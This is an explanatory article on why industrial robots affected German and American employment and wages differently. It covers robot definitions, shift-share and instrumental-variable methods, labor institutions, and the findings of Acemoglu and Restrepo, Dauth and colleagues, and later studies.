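# Why industrial robots affected German and American labor markets differently

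## What are industrial robots, and how did the two countries differ when they arrived?

Industrial robots are programmable machines, most of them jointed arms, that weld, paint, assemble and move goods in factories. The number in use in the United States and western Europe grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that robots lowered employment and wages in the United States. Although Germany had several times as many robots per worker, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), which used much the same method, found that new service jobs there made up for the factory jobs that robots removed.

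### What counts as a robot

Both teams took their robot numbers from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade association. The IFR's statistical yearbook, *World Robotics 2025* (Müller 2025), uses a slightly modified version of an international standard's definition. An industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes of motion, either fixed in place or mobile, for use in industrial automation. "Reprogrammable" means that a user can change the robot's motions without rebuilding it. "Multipurpose" means that a user can adapt it to a different job, for example from welding car doors to stacking boxes, if necessary by changing its hardware.

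A good deal of automation therefore falls outside the count. Acemoglu and Restrepo give textile looms, elevators, cranes and conveyor belts as examples of machines that serve one purpose or need an operator. The federation also leaves out robots controlled by a larger machine, which it calls dedicated robots. These include loaders built into machine tools, equipment that places components on circuit boards, and automated warehouse storage. It classes the wheeled vehicles that carry parts around a plant as service robots, but counts any arm mounted on them. Software alone is not counted, because the definition requires a manipulator, something that physically moves. This excludes programs that schedule production or process invoices, even though they may save as much labor as a welding arm.

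The stock of robots is also an estimate. Suppliers report how many robots they install or ship each year. For every country except Japan, the federation adds up the last twelve years of installations, assuming that each robot works for exactly twelve years. According to Müller, a pilot study in 2000 suggested that fifteen years might be more accurate, while some recent low-cost models probably last less than five. The American data are less detailed than the German data. Through 2010 the federation published a single figure for North America, though the United States made up more than 90 percent of that market. Breakdowns by industry begin in 2004 for the American data and in 1994 for the German data.

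### How many robots, and where

*German Robots*, an earlier paper by the German team of Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017), compares the number of robots per worker across the whole economy in the two countries in 1994 and 2014. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publishes a different measure, robot density, which divides the robot stock by the number of employees in manufacturing alone. Its figures for 2024 come from *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. Its newest figures, for 2025, appeared in November 2026, and the Spanish trade publication Interempresas reported them in *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*.

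| Measure | Year | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots per 1,000 workers, whole economy | 1994 | almost 2 | about 0.5 |
| Robots per 1,000 workers, whole economy | 2014 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2024 | 449 | 307 |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2025 | 469 | 323 |

The upper and lower halves of the table can't be read as one series, because one counts robots per worker and the other counts robots per factory worker. Most of the apparent narrowing of Germany's lead over the decade comes from this change of denominator. Manufacturing provided about 25 percent of German jobs in 2014 and less than 9 percent of American ones. Assuming that practically all robots are in factories, which is close to the truth, 7.6 robots per 1,000 German workers equals roughly 30 per 1,000 factory workers, and the American figure of 1.6 equals roughly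 18. Germany's lead in 2014 was therefore nearly five to one per worker but less than two to one per factory worker. By 2025 the lead per factory worker was about one and a half to one.

The number of robots per factory worker better indicates how far production has changed, and by that measure American plants were behind German ones, but not by a huge margin. The number of robots per worker in the whole economy indicates how large the shock was relative to the labor market. By that measure the German shock was much larger, which makes the employment findings surprising.

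The American rise also came later, mostly after 2000. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the United States at about 0.4 robots per 1,000 workers in the early 1990s, 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in the late 2000s. They attribute Europe's head start largely to aging. In countries such as Germany, where the population was aging fast, middle-aged workers, who do most production work, became scarce, which gave firms more reason to develop and buy robots. Germany also became a large exporter of the technology, with robot-related exports per worker more than six times the American level. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that American firms installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025, 12 percent more than the year before, while German firms installed fewer than 25,000, a fall of 8 percent. Germany still adds more robots per worker, because the American workforce is several times as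 large.

In both countries, robots are concentrated in car making. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the automotive industry uses 38 percent of existing robots, compared with 15 percent for electronics, 10 percent for plastics and chemicals, and 7 percent for metal products. In Germany, the branches of the car industry added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers between 1994 and 2014. Makers of rubber and plastic goods, electronic components and household appliances also added many robots, but far fewer than the car industry. Robot use fell in a few industries, such as measuring instruments.

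Because car plants are large and few, these robots are concentrated in a few places. The German districts with the most robot-intensive mix of industries are Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, which have large Volkswagen, BMW and Audi plants. Dauth and colleagues calculate that the average German district could expect 4.6 more robots per 1,000 workers over the two decades, given the industries it started with. A handful of car towns pull that average up, and three-quarters of districts were below it. Any study that compares German regions therefore has to make sure it is not simply comparing car towns with everywhere else. The car industry remains the largest user of robots in Germany, though its share is shrinking.

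### How a robot can destroy jobs and create them

Acemoglu and Restrepo think of production as a list of tasks, each of which either a worker or a machine can do. When robots become able to do a task that people did, the demand for labor changes in two ways. The displacement effect lowers it as machines take over the task. The productivity effect raises it because cheaper production expands output, which requires more of the tasks that people still do.

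Suppose a factory makes 1,000 car frames a week with 100 workers, of whom 40 weld and 60 cut, fit and inspect. Each worker costs $1,000 a week, so labor comes to $100 a frame. Materials cost another $100, and the frame sells for $200. The factory then buys welding robots that cost $20,000 a week to run and finance, compared with $40,000 for the welders. The robots replace all 40 welders, and this loss of jobs is called the displacement effect.

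The factory now makes a frame for $180. If it cuts its price by the same 10 percent and customers order 10 percent more, it must make 1,100 frames a week, and the cutting, fitting and inspecting take 66 people instead of 60 (100 × 0.6 × 1.1 = 66). The productivity effect restores six of the forty lost jobs. To restore all forty, the factory would have to sell about 1,667 frames a week, two-thirds more than before. A 10 percent price cut will rarely raise sales that much in a closed market, but it might for a firm that takes customers from foreign competitors.

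Much of the productivity effect arises outside the factory. If customers kept buying only 1,000 frames, they would have $20,000 a week left to spend on other things, enough to pay 20 people somewhere else. The money spent on the robots becomes income too. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that about two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to specialized local firms that install, program and maintain it. None of this guarantees the displaced welder a job. The new work may be in another town or require other skills, and the savings may go to shareholders instead of customers.

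How much the robot saves turns out to be decisive. Acemoglu and Restrepo define the cost saving as

π = 1 − (cost of the task done by robot ÷ cost of the task done by workers).

In the example, π is 0.5. If the robots had cost $38,000 a week, π would have been 0.05. The factory would still have replaced all 40 welders, because robots were still cheaper, but the price of a frame would have fallen by only 1 percent, and a matching rise in orders would have brought back less than one job. Robots that are only slightly cheaper than people do the most harm to employment, because they displace just as many workers and create hardly any new demand. In the model, labor demand falls when π is small and can rise when it is large. Ordinary capital investment, which doesn't take over workers' tasks, always raises wages and employment in the same model.

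Theory alone therefore does not settle whether robots reduce employment. The calculation also leaves out any rules about who may be dismissed, who decides how the plant reorganizes, or whether a welder can learn other work. Germany and the United States differed a great deal on these matters.

### Labor institutions in Germany and the United States

In Germany, employees of any plant with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council. Nearly all large plants have one, but most small plants do not. Members serve four-year terms, the employer pays the costs, and in bigger plants some members do council work full time. The council represents everyone in the plant below senior management, whether or not they belong to a union, but it may not call a strike. Management must inform and consult the council about many decisions, and needs its agreement on some, such as those about working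 hours.

Unions handle most pay bargaining, and they do so above the level of the plant. In the metalworking industries, which include car making, the union IG Metall negotiates with regional employers' associations, and their agreements set pay scales and weekly hours for every member firm. Two competing suppliers in the same region may therefore pay their welders on the same scale. But Volkswagen has its own agreement with IG Metall, some firms belong to no association, and since the 1990s many sector agreements have let plants in difficulty depart from the common terms. Sector agreements covered most employees in western Germany in the early 1990s and cover a smaller share now.

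American unions usually have to organize one workplace at a time. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a union gains the right to bargain for a defined group of employees, typically those at a single site, when a majority of them support it, usually in a secret ballot. The contract then covers only that group, not employees of competing firms. Here too the car industry is partly an exception, since the United Auto Workers negotiates company-wide contracts with General Motors, Ford and Stellantis (formerly Chrysler), but most of the plants that foreign car makers built in the southern states have no union. About one in nine private-sector workers belonged to a union in the early 1990s, and about one in fifteen by the mid-2010s. Plants without a union generally have no elected body to represent employees. The 1935 act also forbids employers to set up or finance organizations that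 deal with them on workers' behalf. Congress wrote this rule to prevent sham company unions, but it also impedes German-style councils.

German law restricts dismissal. Once an employee has worked for six months in a firm above a small size, today more than ten staff, the employer can dismiss them only because of their conduct, their capacity to do the work, or a pressing business need. Installing a robot can create such a need, but the employer must still check whether the firm has another suitable vacancy. When choosing which of several comparable workers to dismiss for business reasons, the employer must weigh length of service, age, dependants and disability. The statutory notice period increases with service, up to seven months after twenty years. Employees may challenge a dismissal in a labor court, and many such cases end in a settlement with severance pay.

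American employment is at will by default. In every state except Montana, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, with or without a reason, unless the reason is one the law forbids, such as race or union activity. Federal law does not require the employer to look for another job for the worker or to pay severance. Since 1989, larger employers have had to give sixty days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Union contracts often add protections, typically requiring just cause for firing and that the most recently hired be laid off first, but these cover only workers under the contract.

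Most German production workers have served a dual apprenticeship. A school leaver signs a training contract with a firm, usually for three years or a little more. Apprentices spend three or four days a week at work for a modest wage and the rest at a public vocational school, then take a final examination run by a local chamber of commerce or crafts. There are over 300 recognized occupations, including industrial mechanic. Employers and unions help write the curriculum for each, and the certificate has the same value throughout Germany. In the average German district in 1994, according to Dauth and colleagues, vocational training was the highest qualification of about 80 percent of workers, and about 8 percent had a university degree.

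The United States has no apprenticeship system on that scale. Registered apprentices work mostly in the construction trades and make up well under one percent of the workforce. In the 1990s, young Americans typically entered factory work straight from high school and learned the job on the line from the employer's instructors or colleagues. Community colleges teach technical courses, sometimes with local firms, but the content varies from place to place. Production workers' skills were therefore often specific to one plant, and few workers had a certificate that another employer would recognize.

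## How do economists isolate the effect of robots on a region?

Comparing employment in regions that have many robots with employment in regions that have few would not isolate the effect of robots, because the factors that determine where and when firms install them can also affect employment directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo give two examples. American car makers might buy more robots because their unions push up wages, and higher wages could reduce employment even without robots. A recession in Detroit could change both how many robots its car plants buy and how many people they employ.

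The comparison is also impossible in practice because the IFR's data give the number of robots by industry and country, but not by region. The American and German teams therefore predicted the rise in robots in each region from its initial mix of industries. Economists call this a shift-share design. The "shifts" are national changes in each industry, and the "shares" are the industries' initial shares of local jobs.

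### The shift-share formula

A region's robot exposure is

exposure of region r = Σⱼ (share of r's jobs in industry j) × (national rise in robots in j per 1,000 workers in j),

where Σⱼ means adding up the products for all industries. The job shares and the numbers of workers both come from the start of the period. Otherwise a region that lost factory jobs to robots would look less exposed for that very reason.

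Here is the calculation for two invented regions:

| Industry | Robots added nationally per 1,000 workers | Share of jobs in region A | Share of jobs in region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100 | 10% | 1% |
| Plastics | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Everything else | 0 | 70% | 79% |

Region A's exposure is 0.10 × 100 + 0.20 × 10 = 12 robots per 1,000 workers. Region B's is 0.01 × 100 + 0.20 × 10 = 3. The whole gap of nine robots comes from the car industry.

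Now suppose that the share of adults with a job falls by 5 percentage points in A and by 0.5 points in B. The difference is 4.5 points for nine extra robots, or half a point per robot. Two regions would prove little, since they will differ in many other ways. Acemoglu and Restrepo used 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents both live and work, and Dauth and colleagues used 402 German districts. Both teams estimated an equation of the form

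change in employment in r = β × exposure of r + controls + everything else,

in which β is the change in employment that goes with one more predicted robot per 1,000 workers.

The controls matter because industrial robots are used in factories, where employment was also changing for other reasons. A German district with one more predicted robot per 1,000 workers typically had a manufacturing share about two-thirds of a percentage point higher in 1994. Dauth and colleagues therefore control for the job shares of nine broad groups of industries, trade with China and eastern Europe, and investment in computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for Chinese imports, routine jobs, and the local share of textiles, paper and printing. Those industries used few robots but shrank fast because of imports and digital media. Without the control for these industries, the estimated job loss from robots is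 about 30 percent smaller, because some regions with low exposure to robots were losing jobs for these other reasons.

The formula's prediction is accurate only if an industry adds robots at the same rate everywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this indirectly with data on the location of firms that install and program robots. They found more of these firms in the more exposed commuting zones.

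The two teams did not measure the national rise in robots in quite the same way. The German team divided the increase in each industry's robots by its initial number of workers. The American team then subtracted the robots that the industry would have needed just to keep up with its own growth:

adjusted rise = (increase in robots ÷ initial workers) − (growth of output × initial robots ÷ initial workers).

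If an industry goes from 10 to 30 robots per 1,000 initial workers while its output grows by 20 percent, the plain rise is 20. Two of those robots (20 percent of 10) reflect growth, so the adjusted rise is 18. The adjustment comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which only robots that take over new tasks displace workers. It makes little difference to their results because few industries had many robots in 1993. The plain rise accounts for 96 percent of the variation between industries in the adjusted measure. German industry started with more robots, so the adjustment would probably change the German figures more.

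### Robots in other countries as an instrument

Exposure does not depend on local events after the start date, but it may still reflect events across a whole national industry. If American car makers bought robots because of trouble with their unions, every car town would have both high exposure and union trouble. Both teams therefore use an instrument, a variable that predicts robot exposure but has no other link to local employment. They calculate it with the same shift-share formula, using the number of robots each industry installed in other rich countries. When robots get better at welding, car plants in France, Italy and the United States all buy them. A dispute between American car makers and their unions should not affect how many robots French plants buy.

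The economists first estimate how much of a region's exposure the foreign figures predict, then relate changes in employment to that predicted part alone. The foreign figures predict exposure well in both countries. In the United States, one more robot per 1,000 workers in exposure measured with European figures goes with 1.15 more in exposure measured with American figures.

| | United States | Germany |
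|---|---|---|
| Regions | 722 commuting zones | 402 districts |
| Industries | 19 | 25 |
| Main period for employment | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
| Year of job shares | 1990 | 1994 |
| Countries in the instrument | Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Sweden | Finland, France, Italy, Norway, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Year of job shares in the instrument | 1970 | 1984 (1994 in the east) |
| Adjustment for industry growth | Yes | No |

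Acemoglu and Restrepo chose countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics, so that robot purchases there would show where the technology was heading. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern might be less relevant, though including it does not change their conclusions. They used each industry's share of jobs in 1970 so that robots installed before 1990 could not have influenced the shares. Because American data on robots by industry start only in 2004, they scaled up the increase from 2004 to 2007 to estimate the increase over the whole period.

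The instrument works only if the industries that adopted robots quickly abroad were not gaining or losing jobs at home for some other reason. This assumption could fail in at least two ways. The same shock, such as Chinese competition or a new kind of software, might affect an industry in every rich country and lead firms everywhere to both buy robots and cut staff. Foreign robots might also reduce American employment directly. If they make imported car parts cheaper, American suppliers lose orders, and the estimate would wrongly count the lost jobs as an effect of American robots.

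Acemoglu and Restrepo have fairly good answers to both worries. Within manufacturing, robots tended to spread more in industries where Chinese imports grew less (the correlation is −0.39), so Chinese competition is unlikely to explain job losses in regions with many robots. Their estimates also change little when they control for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea, the leaders in robotics. Dauth and colleagues treated each of their seven countries as a separate instrument, so they could test whether the seven produced conflicting estimates. The estimates did not conflict, but a slump or boom that affected all European car makers would distort all seven in the same direction, and the test would not detect this. The risk is greater for the German estimates than for the American ones, because German firms sell in the same market as firms in most of the seven countries.

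### Hundreds of regions but few industries

In *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2025) distinguish two ways to justify a design of this kind. The first requires a region's initial mix of industries (the shares) to be unrelated to anything else that later changed its employment. That is hard to believe of car towns, where anything that affects the car industry also affects local employment. The second allows the mix to have any cause, but requires the differences in robot adoption between industries (the shifts) to be as good as random. Dauth and colleagues use the second approach.

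The same three economists worked out what this second justification requires in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018). They proved that the estimate from a regional regression is identical to one from a regression across industries:

β = Σₙ sₙgₙȳₙ ÷ Σₙ sₙgₙx̄ₙ.

Here gₙ is the shock to industry n, the rise in robots abroad, and sₙ is the industry's average share of jobs. The term ȳₙ is the average change in employment across regions, and x̄ₙ is their average exposure. Both averages are taken after removing the influence of the controls, and they give more weight to regions with more of industry n. The evidence therefore comes from differences between industries, however many regions there are. The result is reliable only if many industries have independent shocks and none accounts for much of the total.

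The robot studies don't meet this condition well, because they have 19 and 25 industries and the car industry dominates. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the car industry's share of local jobs explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure between commuting zones. They also calculate that the industry's weight in the estimate is between 50 and 90 percent in their main regressions. As they acknowledge, anything else that happened to car-making regions in those years could affect the result.

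Both teams separated exposure to robots in the car industry from exposure to robots in other industries. In the United States, the two kinds of exposure have similar effects on employment and wages. In Germany, they have similar effects on factory jobs, but nearly all of the growth in services is associated with robots in the car industry. The estimates for other industries are much less precise, so "similar" means only that neither team detected a difference.

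Having few industries also makes it harder to say how precise the estimates are. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and the usual formula is correct only if regions are independent observations. Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt are hundreds of kilometers apart, but both make cars, so both lose jobs when car sales fall, even if robots play no part. Treating them as independent makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Allowing for links between neighboring regions does not solve the problem, because these towns are linked by their industry rather than their location.

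Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, showed how serious this can be. They took the real changes in employment and wages in 722 American commuting zones between 2000 and 2007, and the real local shares of 396 manufacturing industries. Then, 30,000 times, they gave each industry a random number as its shock, calculated every zone's exposure, and tested whether exposure had an effect. Because the shocks were random, any effect was a false alarm, and a sound test at the 5 percent level should find one in about 5 percent of cases. With ordinary standard errors, the test found an effect on manufacturing employment in 56 percent of cases. Allowing for links between zones in the same state reduced this only to 45 percent.

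Their remedy is a formula that in effect groups the evidence by industry. If every region had only one industry, the formula would treat all the car towns as one cluster, all the steel towns as another, and so on. Dauth and colleagues report the resulting standard errors next to the ordinary ones. For the effect on German factory employment, the standard error rises from 0.16 to 0.29, so the estimate is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a related correction by Borusyak and colleagues and found no systematic change. They think this is because they already control for the main shocks to American industries, such as Chinese imports.

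Even the corrected figures may overstate how certain the results are. Adão and colleagues found that their formula still produces too many false positives when there are few industries or when one is much larger than the others. Dauth and colleagues use a version designed for few industries, which should help but doesn't change the car industry's dominance.

### Checks for earlier trends

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether the exposed regions were already in decline before the robots came, because an existing decline could be mistaken for an effect of robots. They found that exposure after 1993 was not related to changes in employment and wages between 1970 and 1990. For the share of people with a job, the coefficient is practically zero (0.006, with a standard error of 0.07). Their main results also hold when they control for these earlier changes. The estimated effects are therefore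 unlikely to reflect the long decline of the industrial Midwest, although they could still reflect a different shock that began at about the same time as the robots.

The German check covers western districts from 1984 to 1994, and its results are less clear. Factory employment had, if anything, been growing faster in the districts that robots would later affect most. An earlier decline therefore cannot explain the later loss of factory jobs, and the estimate of that loss barely changes when Dauth and colleagues control for the earlier trend. Service employment had also been growing somewhat faster in those districts, and controlling for this lowers the estimated gain in service jobs in western Germany by about a fifth. Dauth and colleagues repeat the test without the instrument in the online appendix, and there the earlier difference in service growth disappears. The gain in service jobs,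 which sets the German result apart, is thus a little less certain than the loss of factory jobs.

### From regional to national effects

A regional comparison can only show how regions exposed to robots fared relative to others. Suppose that robots eliminate 500 jobs in region A, and that cheaper cars leave customers with more to spend, which creates five jobs in each of the country's 100 regions. National employment is unchanged, but A has lost 495 jobs and every other region has gained five, a difference of 500. The regression would show the full loss of 500 jobs because it cannot measure a benefit that every region shares.

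Migration also complicates the comparison. If people who lose their jobs in A move to B and find work there, employment falls in A and rises in B, so the gap between them exaggerates the national loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo reduce this problem by measuring employment relative to population. They also estimate that about a quarter of the fall in the number of jobs in exposed zones reflects a smaller population, though their estimates of migration are imprecise.

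To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to combine their regional estimates with a model of how regions affect each other. The model assumes that every region buys goods from all the others, so robots in Michigan lower prices in Texas. Profits go to households across the country. Services such as haircuts and construction depend on local customers, so they shrink where robots reduce local incomes. Acemoglu and Restrepo took some of the model's numbers from other research. For example, they assumed that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent. They did not know how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages, or how quickly robot services become more expensive as demand for them grows. They chose values for these two quantities that made the model reproduce their regional estimates.

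The calculation implies that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the national share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points, about half the 0.39-point drop in a region relative to others. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that other reasonable parameter values give similar results, but they advise more caution about the national figure than the regional one. Changing the parameters does not test the model's structure, which leaves out migration and trade with other countries. The model therefore cannot account for jobs that an industry might add by using robots to win foreign customers.

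Dauth and colleagues note that regional designs like theirs are poorly suited to measuring national effects. Their finding of no effect on total employment means that employment changed about as much in exposed districts as in others. The national effect would be positive if cheaper production created jobs all over Germany, or negative if the new service jobs in car-making districts would otherwise have gone to other parts of the country.

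## What did robots do to American employment and wages?

Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about 120,000 industrial robots, roughly one for every 1,000 workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that these robots lowered the share of Americans with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That comes to about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. They derived these national figures from local effects, which were larger. In a commuting zone with one more robot per 1,000 workers, the share of people with a job fell by 0.39 percentage points relative to other zones, and hourly wages fell by 0.77 percent.

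### From local losses to a national total

The employment figure covers private-sector employees, but including public employees and the self-employed gives similar results. For wages, Acemoglu and Restrepo sorted workers into 250 groups by sex, age, education and race, and compared each group's pay in 1990 and 2007. A simple average would have been misleading because it rises when low-paid workers lose their jobs.

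The local estimate implies that each robot reduced employment in its own commuting zone by about six jobs. One robot per 1,000 workers is 0.6 robots per 1,000 people, since many people don't work, and a drop of 0.39 percentage points is 3.9 jobs lost per 1,000 people. Dividing 3.9 by 0.6 gives a little over six.

The effect of robots could differ greatly between places. Predicted exposure was about one robot per 1,000 workers higher in Pittsburgh than in Omaha, and about nine higher in Detroit than in West Palm Beach. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the share of people with a job fell by roughly 4 percentage points in Detroit relative to West Palm Beach. For the average zone, though, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate by the same method that the rise in Chinese imports lowered this share by about 1 percentage point, two and a half times the effect of robots.

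In a 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo had reported nearly the same local effects but a wide range of national ones.

| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers | 2017 working paper | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Local share of people with a job | −0.37 points | −0.39 points |
| Local wages | −0.73% | −0.77% |
| National share of people with a job | −0.18 to −0.34 points | −0.2 points |
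| National wages | −0.25% to −0.5% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost nationally per robot | 3 to 5.6 | 3.3 |

The national figures differ because Acemoglu and Restrepo changed their model of how regions affect each other. The 2017 model left out local services, such as shops and builders, although exposed zones had lost many jobs in them. If robots had taken over all the lost work, each robot would have had to do the work of about 6.5 people, and the model then gave a national loss of 5.6 jobs per robot. The lower figure of 3 counts only the jobs lost in the most automated industries. It assumes that the other jobs disappeared because local people had less to spend, and that such losses would not add up to a national loss.

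The 2020 model includes local services and assumes that a robot does the work of only three people. Its result is near the lower end of the earlier range.

The national total could therefore be wrong even if the local estimates are right. It is especially sensitive to how much money robots are assumed to save. The 2017 paper assumed a saving of 30 percent, which gave a national loss of 5.6 jobs per robot and a wage loss of 0.5 percent. A saving of 50 percent reduced those losses to 4.65 jobs and 0.2 percent. With a saving of 10 percent, the national losses were practically as large as the local ones.

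### Which jobs and workers were affected

Within manufacturing, employment fell in the industries that installed many robots, such as cars, plastics and chemicals, metals, electronics and food. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no significant effect in the rest of manufacturing. National data on 19 industries are consistent with the regional results. Industries that added more robots increased their output (measured as value added) but paid less in total wages. One more robot per 1,000 workers in an industry was associated with a wage bill about 0.9 percent lower, relative to other industries. A fall in demand for these industries' products would have reduced output too, so it is unlikely to explain the lost jobs.

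Services lost jobs as well. One more robot in the European-based exposure measure goes with a fall of 0.45 percentage points in the share of people with a job, and manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 points of that. Most of the rest was in construction, retail and personal services, which depend on local spending. So only about two of the six local jobs lost per robot were in factories. The service losses are the main difference from Germany, where service employment grew in the districts most exposed to robots.

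Nearly two jobs were lost elsewhere for each factory job lost, a ratio large enough to be one reason to suspect that something besides robots was hurting these places. But according to the same estimates, robots also lowered wages, so people who kept their jobs had less to spend too. House prices and rents fell in exposed zones, which is consistent with a general decline in local demand.

The largest losses were in manual and repetitive occupations, including machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. No other group of occupations clearly gained. If the productivity effect created new jobs in the United States, they did not appear where the robots were.

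One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of men with a job by 0.57 percentage points and the share of women by 0.34. Men lost jobs mainly in manufacturing, while women lost more outside it. Employment and wages fell at every level of education below a master's degree, and people with a master's or doctorate did not gain either. Among workers without a college degree, wages fell for all but the highest paid. Among college graduates, they fell significantly only for roughly the lowest-paid seventh.

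In exposed zones, wage income fell sharply, but income from other sources, such as profits and dividends, did not change significantly. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this is because the owners of firms that use and install robots often live in other regions. Their national model implies that one more robot per 1,000 workers raises capital income by 1.87 percent.

In later work, the same two economists compared demographic groups instead of regions. Wages and employment fell in the groups most exposed to automation, according to a summary by Acemoglu (2026). This supports the regional findings without relying on a comparison between car towns and other places. But the later work covers specialized software as well as robots, so it can't confirm how large the effect of robots alone was.

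### Where people without work went

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about three-quarters of the extra people without a job had left the labor force, meaning they were not looking for work, and one-quarter were unemployed. At six lost jobs per robot, between four and five people left the labor force for each robot. Lerch (2020), in *Robots and Non-participation in the US*, compared regions in a similar way and found that two people left per robot. In a later policy brief, *Robots and Non-Participation*, Di Giacomo and Lerch put the number at four for 1993 to 2014.

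Di Giacomo and Lerch found that younger people responded to robots by getting more education, while older workers left the labor force permanently, through early retirement or disability insurance. People with little education were harmed most. Most of this would not show up in the unemployment rate, which counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work.

Few people seem to have moved away. Lerch found no evidence that displaced workers left the exposed regions. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that these regions lost population, but not in every version of their analysis. Such losses would still be compatible with Lerch's finding, because a region's population can also shrink when fewer people move in.

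The evidence on disability insurance is mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that people in exposed zones used more disability and retirement benefits. But *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026), which used confidential Social Security Administration records for 2004 to 2016, found that new applications for disability insurance fell. One more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about 8 fewer applications a year per 100,000 working-age residents, and the fall was largest among people aged 55 to 64.

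Both findings could be right. Some displaced workers may claim benefits even as total applications fall, because robots also take over heavy and dangerous work. Altindag and colleagues cite earlier research that found fewer work injuries where firms used more robots. The findings also cover different periods, and the exposed zones were no longer losing jobs in the later one.

### Did the losses continue after 2007?

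Acemoglu and Restrepo ended their main analysis in 2007 to exclude the Great Recession. Their figures for 2007 pool surveys from 2006 to 2008, so they include some of the recession, which began in December 2007, but most of its job losses came later. They also estimated the effects for other periods. The table gives the local effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers, with standard errors in parentheses.

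| Period | Share of people with a job, points | Hourly wages, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 (0.09) | −0.77 (0.15) |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 (0.07) | −1.19 (0.18) |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 (0.08) | −1.13 (0.17) |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 (0.07) | −1.60 (0.19) |

The result predates the recession, so the recession did not create it. When the period runs to 2014, the loss of employment is smaller and the loss of wages larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages in exposed zones kept falling, which led employers to hire some people back. If so, the damage persisted, but more of it took the form of low pay.

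Studies that start later find no overall loss of jobs. Chung and Lee's *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* covers 2005 to 2016. According to a summary by ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank, the study found that robots at first lowered employment and wages, but that the effect then reversed and each robot added 13 to 16 jobs. Altindag and colleagues, who built their measure of exposure with help from Restrepo's code, which he shared with them, also found an early decline in employment. The effect later became positive, and exposed zones had no overall loss between 2004 and 2016. Employment rose among people aged 55 to 64. The Century Foundation, another think tank, also reports that some groups without a college degree gained jobs as robots spread after the recession.

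One explanation is that the productivity effect takes time, because plants may need years to reorganize around robots, lower their prices and win customers. Another is that the later figures reflect the recovery of the car industry. American car sales collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and climbed to a record in 2016. According to Altindag and colleagues, car makers installed 81 percent of the new robots in the United States between 2004 and 2016. Regions that made cars would have gained jobs in the recovery with or without robots, but much of that gain would be measured as an effect of robots under the regional method.

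Altindag and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the car industry. They calculate that their 19 industries provide only about as much independent information as two would. The fall in disability applications remains when they control for changes in local car employment, and when they let zones with different amounts of car making follow different trends. These checks make the finding on applications more credible, but a rebound in car making could still explain much of the turn in employment.

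The starting year also matters. American manufacturing lost about three million jobs between 2000 and 2004. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates from 2000 onward include those years, but the two later studies do not. It is therefore safer to conclude that the losses of the 1990s and early 2000s did not continue at the same rate than to conclude that robots began to create jobs. A gain of 13 to 16 jobs per robot is especially hard to attribute to the robots themselves, since it is more than twice as large as the original loss.

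### Was it robots, or the decline of the old car regions?

The car industry could distort the earlier results in the opposite direction. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler lost customers to foreign companies, which built many of their American plants in the South, so national car output could keep growing while the old car towns of Michigan and Ohio lost jobs. Predicted exposure is highest in those towns because Acemoglu and Restrepo based it on where industries were in 1970, before most of the foreign companies' plants existed.

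Leaving out the ten most exposed zones, seven of which are in Michigan, raised the estimated employment loss from 0.45 to 0.57 points. Both figures use the European-based exposure measure, so they are slightly larger than the main estimate of 0.39. Leaving out Detroit alone did not change the conclusion, and neither did comparing zones only with others in the same state, which removes any general difference between states such as Michigan and Tennessee.

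They also estimated the effect of robots outside the car industry separately. One more of these robots per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.37 points, compared with 0.46 for robots in the car industry. This is the most persuasive answer, though the estimate for other industries is less certain, with a standard error of 0.12 compared with 0.07. That estimate can also be fragile. In the 2017 version by Acemoglu and Restrepo, it was about the same size but no longer statistically significant in their main comparison of 1990 with 2007 when they measured employment with business records instead of the census.

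Firms that bought robots may also have bought other labor-saving technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for investment in computers and in capital generally, and the estimated effect of robots hardly changed. Those other investments were, if anything, associated with higher employment and wages. But Acemoglu and Restrepo conceded in 2017 that the controls cannot capture everything. If installing robots leads a plant to adopt new digital or monitoring systems, the estimate includes the effects of those systems too.

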